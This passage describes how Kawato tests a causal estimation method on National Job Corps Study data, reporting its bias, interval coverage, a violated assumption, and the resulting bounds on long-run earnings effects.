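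Kawato illustrates the method with the National Job Corps Study, which randomly offered job training to young people in the United States. He divided its data into an artificial trial and artificial logs. Third-year earnings were the detailed measurement, the share of weeks worked that year was the coarse one, and fourth-year earnings were the long-run outcome. His estimator had less bias than the alternatives he tried, and its intervals had close to the intended coverage. But weeks worked also predicted later earnings among people in the same earnings category, which violates the second rule. Without that rule, the bounds for the full data included both gains and losses. The bounds included only gains once he assumed that average fourth-year earnings do not fall as third-year earnings rise. Even then, in samples the size of the artificial trial and logs, the confidence intervals excluded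 zero only about half the time.
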